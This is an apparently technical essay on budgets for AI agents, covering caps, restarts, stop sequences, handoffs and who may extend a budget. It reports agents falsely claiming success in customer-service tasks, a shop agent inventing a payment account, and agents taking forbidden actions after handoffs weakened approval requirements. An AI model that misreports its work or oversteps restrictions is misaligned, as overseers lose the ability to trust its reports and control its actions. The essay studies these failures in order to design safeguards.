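In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock from suppliers by email and set its own prices. The researchers ran each main model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, did best, finishing with an average of about $2,218 in cash and stock, but its worst run ended with $476. A person who tried the task once finished with $844.

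The starting balance was effectively a cumulative limit, because the agents could not borrow. It capped the loss but didn't prevent the worst runs from failing. In some, the agent misunderstood when a delivery would arrive and then stopped running the business properly. One agent decided to close the business and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. A lower spending limit would not have helped an agent that had stopped selling.

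In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real money in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. The agent bought metal cubes at customers' request and sold them for less than it had paid, gave discounts when people asked, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

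A limit on purchases would have restricted how many cubes the agent could buy, but it would not have prevented the discounts, the invented account or the missed sale, which reduced the shop's income rather than increasing its spending. An agent that sells things also needs rules on prices, such as a ban on selling below cost without approval. Anthropic later reported better results with newer models and a procedure that made the agent check costs before quoting a price, so these particular mistakes may not be typical of current agents.

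*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customer agents ordered from business agents. The customer agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. A spending limit can't correct this bias, because it checks an offer's price and not its quality.

None of these experiments compared agents with and without a spending limit, so they can't show how much money a limit saves in practice.

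## How large a budget should be

Suppose half the runs of a task finish for $1 and the other half need $20. Capping each run at the average cost, $10.50, is a poor choice because it stops every expensive run about halfway, which brings the total cost to $11.50 per successful run. A cap of $1 has the same success rate and costs $2 per success. A cap of $20 lets every run finish, at an average of $10.50 each.

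Real costs are less regular, but a few runs still tend to be very expensive, which pulls the average well above the cost of a typical run.

### How much coding runs vary

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, four times per task. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but in the most extreme case, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. The most expensive task used about 7 million more tokens per run than the cheapest task, and expensive tasks varied more from run to run.

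The researchers then ranked each task's four runs by cost. Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents more often reopened and edited files they had already worked on.

A low cap can stop runs that would have succeeded with a larger budget. Agents often use more resources because they are having difficulty, and they may need those resources to solve the problem. When Nabi and colleagues varied the cap on 18 short repair tasks, the success rate rose from 63.0% with a cap of about one attempt to 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four.

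A task's token use is hard to predict. Experts had estimated how long each SWE-bench task would take a person, but 6.7% of the tasks they put at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they put at over an hour. Agents also predicted poorly when Bai and colleagues let them inspect the code and estimate their token use before starting. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39 (1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship), and every model tended to guess too low. The estimate cost less than 6% as much as the task itself with GPT-5.2, but more than twice as much with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

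### Setting a cap from past runs

The records of similar tasks offer a more practical starting point:

1. Run a sample of tasks under a loose cap, and record what each run cost and whether it succeeded.
2. Choose a percentile of the cost of the successful runs. The 90th percentile, for example, is the amount within which 90% of them finished.
3. Add a stopping reserve, which the agent may use only to save its work and report its state once the rest has run out.
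4. Check that the first action fits in the cap without touching the reserve.
5. Repeat the calculation when the tasks, the model or the prices change.

The percentile leaves out failed runs because a stuck agent may continue until something stops it, so its usage reflects the loose cap more than the task. Bai and colleagues compared the 100 tasks that every model failed with the 230 that every model solved. GPT-5 used less than 0.5 million more tokens on the failed tasks than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more.

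Failed runs still matter when choosing the percentile, because a higher cap also lets them spend more. Suppose a company has records of 100 runs under a loose cap of $10. Eighty succeeded, and 20 failed after spending the full $10. Of the successful runs, 75% finished within $2.00, 90% within $3.50, 95% within $5.00 and all of them within $9.00. The table assumes that the average cost of the successful runs in each of these cost ranges was the midpoint of the range.

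| Change in the cap | Additional successes | Additional spending | Cost per additional success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 to $3.50 | 12 | $51 | $4.25 |
| $3.50 to $5.00 | 4 | $39 | $9.75 |
| $5.00 to $9.00 | 4 | $88 | $22.00 |

A company that values a finished task at $12 should raise the cap to $5.00 but not to $9.00. With a stopping reserve of $0.30, the full budget is $5.30. A company that values a finished task at $5 should raise the cap no higher than $3.50, so no single percentile suits every company.

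The first action needs a separate check because the tokens reserved for it can exceed the total that a small run actually uses. Nabi and colleagues originally planned to set their caps by a percentile rule, but the middle cap was too small for a first call in 7 of their 11 trial tasks. They switched to multiples of the tokens needed for one attempt, which they estimated as the 75th percentile of first-call use, raised where necessary to the largest amount that any trial task needed to start. Even then, the lowest cap for their larger set of programs, 766 tokens, was too small for 24 of 164 tasks to begin, so they raised it to 1,000. The runtime should therefore repeat the check for every new task.

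Once the company enforces a cap, its new records contain no successful run that exceeded it. If the company recalculates the 90th percentile from those records alone, the cap will fall, and it will fall again at the next revision. The company can prevent this by occasionally running a sample of tasks under a loose cap.

An old cap can become unsuitable when people change how they write requests or when the model changes. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that careful specification can substantially improve token use on some coding tasks, and that a cheap probe can help predict what a new task will cost. In the Bai study, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5.

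The company needs to record how many tokens of each type the runs used, as well as the total in dollars, so that it can adjust for new prices without repeating the runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached text was the largest expense in every phase of the work. A 10% rise in the price of cached tokens would therefore add more to the bill than a 10% rise in the price of output tokens.

### Stopping and starting again

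Sometimes it is cheaper to abandon a long run and start afresh. In the opening example, suppose chance alone decides whether a run costs $1 or $20, and each new run is independent of the last. If the runtime stops every run at $1 and restarts it, each attempt costs $1 and has a one-in-two chance of finishing. The expected total cost E is the first dollar plus, half the time, the cost of starting over:

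E = 1 + ½ × E, so E = $2.

Without restarts, the expected cost is $10.50. More generally, the expected cost with a fixed cutoff is

average spending per attempt / probability of finishing within the cutoff.

A badly chosen cutoff can be worse than none. With a $10 cutoff, an attempt costs $5.50 on average and still has a one-in-two chance of finishing, so retrying until one finishes costs $11 on average. With a $0.99 cutoff, no attempt finishes.

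Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out the theory in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993). A Las Vegas algorithm is a program whose running time depends on chance but whose answer is always correct. If the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to restart at the same cutoff every time. If it is unknown, the program can use cutoffs in the proportions 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which mix many short attempts with a few long ones. The expected time is then within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, and no strategy can guarantee better in the worst case (*Faster Motion Planning via Restarts*, 2025). In the example, someone who didn't know about the $1 runs and began this sequence at 25 cents would spend about $5.57 on average.

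Restarts save money only when some runs are far longer than others. The programming blog Graduate Descent explains that without this "heavy tail", restarts generally don't speed a program up. Suppose a run costs between $1 and $2, with every amount equally likely. The average is $1.50, but stopping and restarting at $1.50 raises the expected cost to $2.75. Coding runs typically differ twofold, which looks more like this case. A restart could save money in the rare cases where they differ thirtyfold.

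The saving also disappears when a run is long because of the task rather than chance. If half the tasks always need $20, runs cut off at $1 never finish them, and 20 attempts at one of these tasks use up the money that would have completed it. Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007) note in *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* that the best schedule may differ from problem to problem, and they developed methods for choosing one schedule for a whole set.

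A simple compromise is to make two attempts with a $1 cutoff and then let a third run spend up to $20.

| Policy | Expected cost if chance decides | Average cost if the task decides |
|---|---|---|
| No restarts | $10.50 | $10.50 |
| Unlimited restarts at $1 | $2.00 | The expensive half never finishes |
| Two attempts at $1, then one of up to $20 | $4.13 | $11.50 |

The compromise saves over $6 if the outcome depends on chance and loses only $1 if it depends on the task, so it is a reasonable choice when nobody knows which is true.

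The theory fits agents imperfectly. An agent can finish using few resources but give a wrong answer, so the runtime must test whether the task is done. Restarting may also repeat actions that affect the outside world, such as placing an order that the agent had already placed shortly before the cutoff.

### Asking the agent how much it still needs

An agent halfway through a task has more information than it had at the start, so its estimates might improve as it works. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models. They recorded complete runs, then replayed each one up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible within the budget.

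The four environments were Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; Search-R1, a set of questions that require searching; SWE-bench; and a simulated warehouse business with limits on cost, time and storage. The researchers recorded 64 runs per model on SWE-bench and 128 in each of the others.

The models that completed the most tasks were not necessarily the best at estimating. On Search-R1, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, in 75.8% of runs, but only 23.1% of its ranges contained the true figure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 71.1% of runs, and 36.5% of its ranges contained the true figure. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between ability and budget awareness, but one passage applies that number to the accuracy of the ranges and another to the prediction of success or failure. Recalculating the correlation from their published results, for the 15 combinations of model and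 environment with a success rate, gives roughly 0.45 on either measure, which is still a loose connection.

All five models underestimated their remaining needs more often than they overestimated them. Their predictions were especially optimistic on runs that eventually failed. After 60% of the budget was gone, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

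Even so, the late warnings had some value. If the runtime had stopped each run at the first "impossible", it would have saved 28% (Opus 4.7) to 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Between 2.2% and 6.6% of the checks gave a verdict of "impossible" on runs that went on to succeed, though the results depended heavily on the environment.

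| Environment | Wrong "impossible" verdicts, per check | Tokens saved on failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–1.2% | 0–19.4% |
| Sokoban | 0–1.5% | 10.8–48.0% |
| SWE-bench | 0% | 7.0–50.7% |
| Warehouse | 3.9–14.8% | 41.9–90.9% |

These rates understate the risk to a whole run, because a run has many checks and a single wrong verdict ends it. In the warehouse, GPT-5.2 gave 176 wrong verdicts. Each run had ten checks, so these verdicts must have affected at least 18 of the 64 runs that would have succeeded. The warehouse accounts for 545 of the 562 wrong verdicts in the study. It is also the most artificial environment, since the researchers chose its targets and limits afterwards so that half the runs would fail.

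The coding results are more encouraging, with no wrong verdicts and up to half the tokens saved on failed runs. But each model had only 18 to 40 failed coding runs, and the savings don't subtract the tokens used to ask for an estimate at every turn. Where a wrong abort would be a serious problem, the runtime could respond to an "impossible" verdict by alerting a person and leaving the run open.

Training helped more with the simpler part of the problem, predicting whether a run could still succeed. On Sokoban, a small Qwen model's accuracy at this rose from 25.5% to about 90% after it trained on examples. Its token ranges improved less. In the version that best balanced width and accuracy, the ranges contained the true figure 47% of the time. Other versions exceeded 90%, but their ranges were up to 2,000 tokens wide, which is too vague to be useful in a task with a 2,500-token budget.

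### Runs that reached a five-million-token cap

When an agent fails a task, it is hard to tell from the outcome alone whether the budget was too small or the agent managed it badly. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave agents 2.6 to 5.6 million items to process, such as product listings. Asking a large model about every item would have been far too expensive (an estimated $17,273 for one of the three tasks with Claude Opus 5), so the agents had to build something cheaper, such as a short program or a small trained model, within ten hours and 5 million tokens. Output tokens counted double, and cached input tokens counted as a tenth.

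Ten models attempted each task twice, for 60 runs in total. The cap ended 21 of them, eight before the agent had delivered the required file of answers. The agents knew that the runtime would stop them at the limit and could check their balance at any time. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should watch the budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of items through paid calls and soon ran out.

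The researchers repeated all 21 runs from scratch. They stated the same budget but didn't enforce the token cutoff. Some of the average scores improved markedly:

| Model and task | Average with the cutoff | Average after the repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 |

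On the detection task, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the third task, judging whether products matched a search, rose by only 0.074.

The repeats barely changed the overall finding. Sonthalia and colleagues compared every run with the same model's score on a sample of 1,000 items answered one at a time. With the cutoff, 48 of the 60 runs fell below the 95% interval around that score, and 47 did after the repeats. This count is a crude measure of the cap's effect, because a run can improve a great deal and still fall below the interval. GPT-5.6 Sol's detection score after the repeats was still only about 86% of its one-at-a-time score. Some of the improvement may be luck, since each repeat was a fresh attempt.

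In the other 39 runs, the agent stopped voluntarily, sometimes far too early. In one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file, saw only the first 49 lines and ignored a message that the display was incomplete. It submitted 49 of about 2.6 million answers with almost 4.95 million tokens left, so a larger budget would have made no difference.

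## Stopping in good order when the budget runs out

Suppose an agent is moving a million customer records to a new database. It copies each batch, then deletes it from the old one. After 600,000 records, its token budget runs out and the runtime cuts it off, leaving both databases incomplete. A machine the agent rented still costs $4 an hour until someone notices it. The agent had also placed a $300 hold on the company's card for extra storage but never completed the purchase, so the company can't use that money. Before its final checks, the agent had posted "Migration complete" on the team's status page. A colleague who believes the message may switch the company's application to the new database, which lacks 400,000 customers.

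A graceful stop involves saving the work, closing open actions and reporting the state of the run. These steps use resources, so the runtime has to start them before the budget runs out.

### The stop sequence

| State | The run enters it when | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The run starts | Anything its permissions allow |
| Warning | Usage passes a first threshold | The same, but the runtime tells it to save its work and plan an ending |
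| Winding down | Usage passes a second threshold | Continue existing work, with no new irreversible actions, sub-agents or rented machines |
| Closing | The next normal action would cut into the stopping reserve | Finish or reverse open actions, release machines, save work and report |
| Stopped | The work is done and nothing remains open | Nothing |
| Waiting for a decision | Work or an action remains open after closing | Nothing until a person decides |

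The runtime enforces these limits by withholding tools, so every tool needs a label showing whether its effects can be undone. The runtime should treat an unlabelled tool as irreversible. It also needs a list of open actions and how to end each one. For example, before the agent rents a machine, the runtime records how to shut it down.

In the closing state, the runtime goes through that list. It lets the agent finish an action if the action is already approved and the reserve is large enough to complete it. Otherwise it reverses the action or, if it can't, reports it as open. In the migration, it could finish the current batch, cancel the $300 hold and correct the message on the status page.

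The run should not return to an earlier state unless a person extends the budget. Settlement can return enough unused tokens to bring usage back below a threshold, but an agent that then starts new sub-agents would soon have to close them again.

### A 100,000-token budget

Suppose the budget is 100,000 tokens, with 10,000 reserved for stopping. As in the earlier example of a growing record, turn k uses 2,000 × k tokens, here counting both input and answer. The warning comes at 50,000 tokens, and the agent begins winding down at 70,000.

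| Turn | Tokens for this turn | Total used | State after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12,000 | 42,000 | Working |
| 7 | 14,000 | 56,000 | Warning |
| 8 | 16,000 | 72,000 | Winding down |
| 9 | 18,000 | 90,000 | Closing |

When the warning arrives, the agent has 34,000 tokens left outside the reserve, enough for only two more turns. A warning threshold based on the number of turns left would be more useful than one based on a percentage.

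Turn 10 would need 20,000 tokens, twice the reserve, so the agent can't close the run in its ordinary loop. The runtime has to send the model a much shorter text with the task, the user's restrictions, the open actions and the latest results. If that text takes 3,000 tokens and each answer at most 1,000, two calls use at most 8,000 tokens. The first can decide what to finish or reverse, and the second can write the agent's part of the report. Ordinary code can do most of the rest, such as shutting down a machine or cancelling a hold, without using tokens.

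If a reversal fails and the agent needs a third call, the remaining 2,000 tokens won't cover it, so the runtime stops calling the model. Fixed code with its own short time limit then saves the files, shuts down machines that are safe to shut down, withdraws the agent's keys and alerts a person. It marks everything else as open or unknown. It shouldn't delete the half-moved records, since they may be the only copies. It also shouldn't take tokens from another run, because that would extend the budget without anyone deciding to.

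A fixed reserve also limits how much the agent may leave open at once. If the report needs up to 4,000 tokens and each open action up to 2,000, the reserve covers three open actions. The runtime can check this before allowing a new one:

tokens used + worst cost of the action + worst cost of closing everything then open ≤ 100,000.

The budgets for disk space, time and purchases need reserves too, because unused tokens can't make up for a shortage in any of them. An agent with a full disk can't save its work however many tokens it has left.

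*Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes a simple reserve for agents that search through several lines of reasoning. If the agent still has no answer when its tool budget runs out or its remaining share of the token budget falls to a set threshold, the software stops the search and makes the model answer from the most promising unfinished line. This suits a research question better than a migration, and the user should know that the software forced the answer.

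The runs with a five-million-token cap had no such backstop. Eight of them, including four by GPT-5.6 Sol, ended without the required file. Sonthalia and colleagues replaced the missing answers with uninformative defaults. An agent can reduce this risk by saving a rough but complete file early and replacing it as the answers improve.

### What older designs teach

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, charges for each instruction in units called gas, and the sender of a transaction sets a limit. If the gas runs out, Ethereum reverses every change the transaction made, though the sender still pays for the gas. This works because all the changes are in records that the network controls. An agent's runtime can do the same inside a sandbox by restoring a snapshot, but this can't undo effects outside the sandbox, such as a sent email.

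Ethereum also has a kind of stopping reserve. Since 2016, a program that calls another can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas. If the called program runs out, its changes are reversed, and the calling program still has at least 1/64 to respond with. The same fraction of 90,000 tokens would be about 1,400, which is too little for the closing calls above, so agents need to reserve a larger share.

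In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a different method for long database jobs. A saga divides the job into steps, each with a compensating step that undoes its effect. If step 4 fails, the software runs the compensating steps for 3, 2 and 1, in that order. In the migration, shutting down the machine compensates for renting it, though the company still pays for the hours used. Switching the application back to the old database compensates for switching it over, but would leave behind any orders customers had placed in the new one. Deleting the old records has no compensating step unless there is a backup, so the agent should copy and check everything before deleting anything.

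Compensation can also fail or cause new harm. A correction to an email doesn't make the recipient forget the original, and the correction can't be undone either.

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories of stop:

| Category | Machine | Comparable stop for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power at once | Kill the run |
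| 1 | Brings the machine to rest under power, then cuts the power | Close open actions, then end the run |
| 2 | Brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on | Pause the run with its machines still available |

A machine's emergency stop must either cut the power at once (category 0) or bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cut the power (category 1), depending on the hazard. Cutting the power at once is right for a saw with a hand near the blade but could make a lifting magnet drop its load. Agents need the same choice. If an agent is sending customers' data to a stranger, the runtime should cut it off immediately, even if that leaves work unfinished, but running out of tokens is rarely that urgent.

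In automated driving, a "minimal risk condition" is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't continue. The best available state depends on the situation. For example, stopping on the hard shoulder of a motorway is usually safer than stopping in a live lane. Reaching that state can also be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. An agent that misunderstands the state of a database could also do damage while cleaning up, so the runtime has to check closing actions as strictly as any others.

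Stopping can be dangerous in some tasks. If an agent controls the cooling of a server room, for example, ending its run could let the servers overheat. The runtime should hand control to a simple thermostat or a person, and keep the agent running until one of them has taken over. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to respond, the reserve has to cover at least 15 minutes of operation. If there is no such fallback, the operator shouldn't give the task a budget that can end it.

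### Slowing down or stopping

Throttling means slowing an agent down as it approaches its limit. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends graduated throttling and approval procedures over abrupt shutdown, so that agents can still complete tasks at a slower pace. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends having both throttling for sustained high use and hard cutoffs for individual runaway sessions. Neither page reports measurements.

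A hard stop protects the total budget, while throttling keeps the service available for longer. Suppose a company's agents share a daily budget of $240 and have spent $180 by noon, or $15 an hour. At that rate the money runs out at 16:00, and a hard stop would leave nobody able to use an agent for the last eight hours of the day. If the company throttles spending to $5 an hour, the remaining $60 lasts until midnight.

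Throttling, like any rate limit, doesn't stop a stuck agent, and it can make a single task more expensive. If the migration needs two more hours at full speed, the rented machine costs another $8. At a tenth of the speed, it costs $80, and the records stay split between two databases for 20 hours. It is better to delay new runs than to slow down one that has open actions.

### Checking that the work is finished

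An agent short of budget may report success too early, but agents also do this when they aren't close to a limit. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. Of the 1,730 failures, about 36% ended with the agent falsely claiming success, such as by reporting a refund that the database didn't show. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

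False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that letting a second party check the real state helps reduce false claims, though telecom was the only domain that allowed this and may have differed in other ways.

Asking another language model to read the conversation is a weak substitute. The best such judge scored 0.64 at separating false successes from real ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Judges tended to rate a conversation as a success if its closing message was confident. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same kind of conversations scored about 0.83. Reviewing the 10% of conversations it ranked most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of the conversations the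 classifier flagged would be false alarms.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tested a stricter rule that lets an agent declare a task complete only with evidence for every required claim. If the answer is a sales total, for example, the agent has to cite the recorded tool results it used. Ordinary code then checks that those results cover the right shops and dates, and recalculates the total. If a check fails, the agent has to continue.

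The first test used 36 synthetic tasks with eight planted faults each, such as a missing answer or evidence from the wrong period. Liu's verifier accepted none of the 288 faulty results, which is unsurprising because Liu designed it to detect faults like these. An existing completion checker accepted 252, the same number as a rule that relied only on the agent's claim to have finished.

The second test is more informative because the agents could continue working, with up to four decisions and three further tool calls per run. In the main analysis of 22 new tasks, 66 runs per method started from incomplete work. The existing checker, now with its usual recovery procedure, let 40 of them end too early, while Liu's verifier let none. Including another 66 runs per method that started from finished work, the verifier led to 97 properly supported completions and the existing checker to 92. The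 counts imply that 35 of the runs that started from incomplete work never reached an accepted completion under Liu's verifier. A runtime therefore needs a way to end a run and report that the work is unfinished.

The stricter rule used an average of 4,653 more tokens per run, almost half of the 10,000-token reserve in the example, so it makes sense to begin these checks while winding down. The verifier also depends on a correct list of required claims and an accurate record of tool results, so it can't confirm that the outside world matches the record.

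### What the next agent needs

If someone lets the work continue later, another agent may have to take over. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much of the earlier work a successor has to rediscover. They interrupted a Qwen model on 75 software repair tasks at up to three points: after its first edit, after its first test result and after its first edit following a failed test. This gave 181 starting points. Three successor models took over from each point, with four different kinds of information. The table shows the results when the successor was also Qwen.

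| Information for the successor | Tasks solved | Median actions and tool results | Median input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| Files and full record | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| Files and free-form summary | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Files and notes with fixed fields | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |

Across the three successors, notes or a full record cut the median input by 42–63%. Notes clearly raised the Devstral model's success rate, from 34.3% of tasks with files only to 43.6–44.8% with notes, but the gains for Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance.

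Notes also protected finished work. In 61 cases, the repair was already correct when the work was interrupted. Devstral left it correct in 77.0% of these cases when it had only the files, and in over 93% with any record or notes.

The savings don't account for writing the notes. At roughly four characters per token, the typical full record was about 20,000 tokens long. Reading it once would take twice the stopping reserve in the example, so the agent should keep its notes up to date during normal work.

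Repeating an action in the outside world can be worse than repeating research. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, give the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but hasn't yet sent the receipt. A successor that starts again pays twice, and one that sees only the payment may declare the task complete. Their software therefore lists the choices and effects the successor must preserve, and the duties that remain, before the successor plans anything. The successor must then propose a plan for all the remaining work, and code checks the whole plan against the list before allowing any changes. Only confirmations from the live system count as proof of completion.

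They tested this on five sets of tasks in which GPT-5.4-mini began the work and GPT-5.5 took over.

| How GPT-5.5 took over | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With the list | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With the list and a full plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| With the list, a full plan and the check | 70.8% | $38.80 |

GPT-5.5 working alone from the start scored 69.6% and cost about $108. The list alone accounts for most of the saving over a direct takeover, and the check produced the largest gain in score. These handoffs were planned transfers to a stronger model, so they may have been easier than taking over from an agent that ran out of budget.

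In an audit, the list contained 62 of the 68 required changes, and two of the six omissions led to false claims of completion. If a live action fails partway through, the software ends the attempt but doesn't undo earlier actions. The next attempt needs a new list based on the state at that point.

A summary can also mention a requirement and still weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,296 trials in which one agent correctly found that an action needed approval, a second wrote the handoff in one of several ways, and a third chose what to do. The third agent never took a forbidden action when the original restriction was passed on directly. When the handoff left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out, the restriction lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and the agent took the forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened 97.2%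 of the restrictions and led to forbidden actions in 31.9% of cases.

Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 weakened handoffs by restoring four facts: that the action must stop, what condition is missing, who can resolve it and what the agent may do instead. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. When the handoffs included the other three facts but didn't explicitly say to stop, the rate was 7.0%. When the handoffs were left unrepaired but the third agent was told to check for authorisation, the rate was 1.6%, though a later agent that received the same text without that instruction could still take the forbidden action.

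The rates don't show how often this happens in practice. The tasks were synthetic, some handoffs included deliberately added deadlines or reassurance, and the third agent had instructions to treat mere caveats as non-blocking. But the problem is easy to fix, because a runtime that stores the user's restrictions separately can copy them into the handoff word for word. It can also enforce them with permissions.

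### The stop report

These experiments suggest what a stop report must contain. The examples continue the migration.

| Item | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| State and reason | Waiting for a decision; working budget of 90,000 tokens exhausted; 8,000 tokens of the reserve used | Runtime |
| Completed work and evidence | 600,000 records moved; the two databases together hold 1 million | Runtime |
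| Unfinished work | 400,000 records still in the old database | Runtime |
| Outside effects | $300 hold cancelled, with the confirmation number; status page corrected | Runtime |
| Unknown outcomes | No reply to the request to shut down a test machine | Runtime |
| Continuing costs | Main machine still running at $4 an hour because it holds the new database; the person who can shut it down | Runtime |
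| Restrictions | Don't switch the application over; the data owner must approve; keep using the old system until then | Copied from the task |
| Saved work and last test | Location of the files; the last test command and its result | Runtime |
| Failed attempts and doubts | Larger batches timed out; some addresses may have the wrong format | Agent |
| Next step | Check 100 addresses, then move the next batch; estimated cost of finishing | Agent |

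The runtime can fill in most of this report from its own records, so the report will be useful even if the reserve runs out before the agent can write its part. The agent's entries need more caution. KC and Budathoki told every successor to treat its predecessor's notes as evidence to check against the current files, but some successors still trusted a wrong interpretation and continued along an unproductive path. A successor should check the unknown outcomes first, because the test machine may have been running since the stop.

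## Who may extend an exhausted budget

When an agent has gone through the stop sequence with work unfinished, escalation lets the person who set the budget, or someone that person has named, decide whether to extend it. The alternative is silent expansion, in which software raises or refills the budget without a decision by anyone responsible for it.

If a budget is increased without the person's knowledge, the agent can spend more than the person agreed to risk. Someone who sets a $10 budget has not agreed to risk $20. The person also misses the warning that the estimate was too low or the run is failing, and so can't decide whether to pay more, narrow the task or give up.

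Moving money within a budget, as when a parent agent gives a sub-agent part of its allowance, differs from extending the budget because it doesn't change the total that the person agreed to.

### Is the unfinished task worth more money?

Suppose an agent could solve 80% of a company's tasks with enough money, and 95% of those solvable tasks finish within the budget. Out of 100 tasks, 76 finish. The other 24 exhaust the budget, and only four of them are solvable. The chance that an unfinished task is solvable is therefore

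0.04 / 0.24 ≈ 17%,

compared with 80% before the run started.

Suppose also that a $4 extension would finish 60% of the solvable cases, and that a finished task is worth $30. The extension then has a 10% chance of success and an expected value of $3, which is less than its cost, so the company should refuse it. The original budget doesn't affect this calculation because the company has already spent it.

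A second extension would be even worse value. Among tasks where the first extension failed, 1.6 are solvable for every 20 that are not, so each has about a 7% chance of being solvable. If another $4 again solved 60% of the solvable tasks, its expected return would be about $1.33.

The first refusal is a fairly close call, though, and a modest change to any one of the assumptions reverses it.

| Assumption | In the example | The extension pays if it is |
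|---|---|---|
| Value of a finished task | $30 | Above $40 |
| Cost of the extension | $4 | Below $3 |
| Tasks the agent could solve | 80% | Above about 85% |
| Solvable tasks that finish within the budget | 95% | Below about 93% |
| Solvable cases that the extension finishes | 60% | Above 80% |

A company that sets its cap at the 90th percentile of successful runs, for example, will have eight solvable tasks among 28 unfinished ones. The same extension is worth $5.14 in that case, so a tight budget justifies more extensions than a generous one. The example also assumes the agent never gives up on unsolvable tasks. If it recognised half of them and stopped early, 14 tasks would exhaust the budget and four of those would be solvable, so the extension would again be worth $5.14.

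Evidence from the run itself can matter more than any of these averages. Suppose 60% of the solvable unfinished runs have passed most of their tests when the money runs out, but only 20% of the unsolvable ones have. A run that has passed most of its tests then has a 37.5% chance of being solvable. Extending it is worth $6.75, compared with $1.64 for a run that hasn't, but a wallet that refills whenever it is empty pays for both extensions.

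### The wallet that refilled itself

*This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, had set his token wallet to charge another $1,000 to a card whenever it ran out. He was writing code with Claude from his phone over a weekend, and at dinner he saw on his usage dashboard that the weekend had cost him $1,000. He blamed some of the waste on using the wrong models and some on the agent's mistakes and conversations that had drifted off course. Jenkins's staff must ask for approval to exceed their limits, but he does not have to.

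The $1,000 set only the size of each charge, though it looked like a limit. At $1,000 every weekend, he would have spent about $4,300 a month without making another decision.

Jenkins consented in a sense, because he chose the refill setting, but that setting put no limit on the total. He thinks the benefits of these tools far outweigh the occasional waste, and that may be true for him. Still, a monthly maximum would have given him the same convenience with a known worst case.

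### The soft budget constraint

In 1976, the Hungarian economist János Kornai began writing about a similar problem, in which state-owned firms in socialist economies could lose money year after year because the state covered their losses. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) calls a budget constraint soft when another institution, typically the state, will pay for overspending. The more likely a firm thinks a rescue is, the softer its constraint. The firm then pays less attention to prices and becomes less efficient, even before its money runs out.

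Suppose a team can spend $20 of its own time writing a careful specification for its agent, which would save $50 of agent spending. If the team thinks the company will cover any overrun with probability q, skipping the specification costs the team (1 − q) × $50 on average. This is less than $20 when q is above 60%, so the team saves by skipping the specification, and the company then loses $50 so that the team can save $20.

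Kornai (2014), in *The soft budget constraint*, argues that this problem develops when people come to expect rescue, not from a single rescue, and that it can appear in many kinds of organisations.

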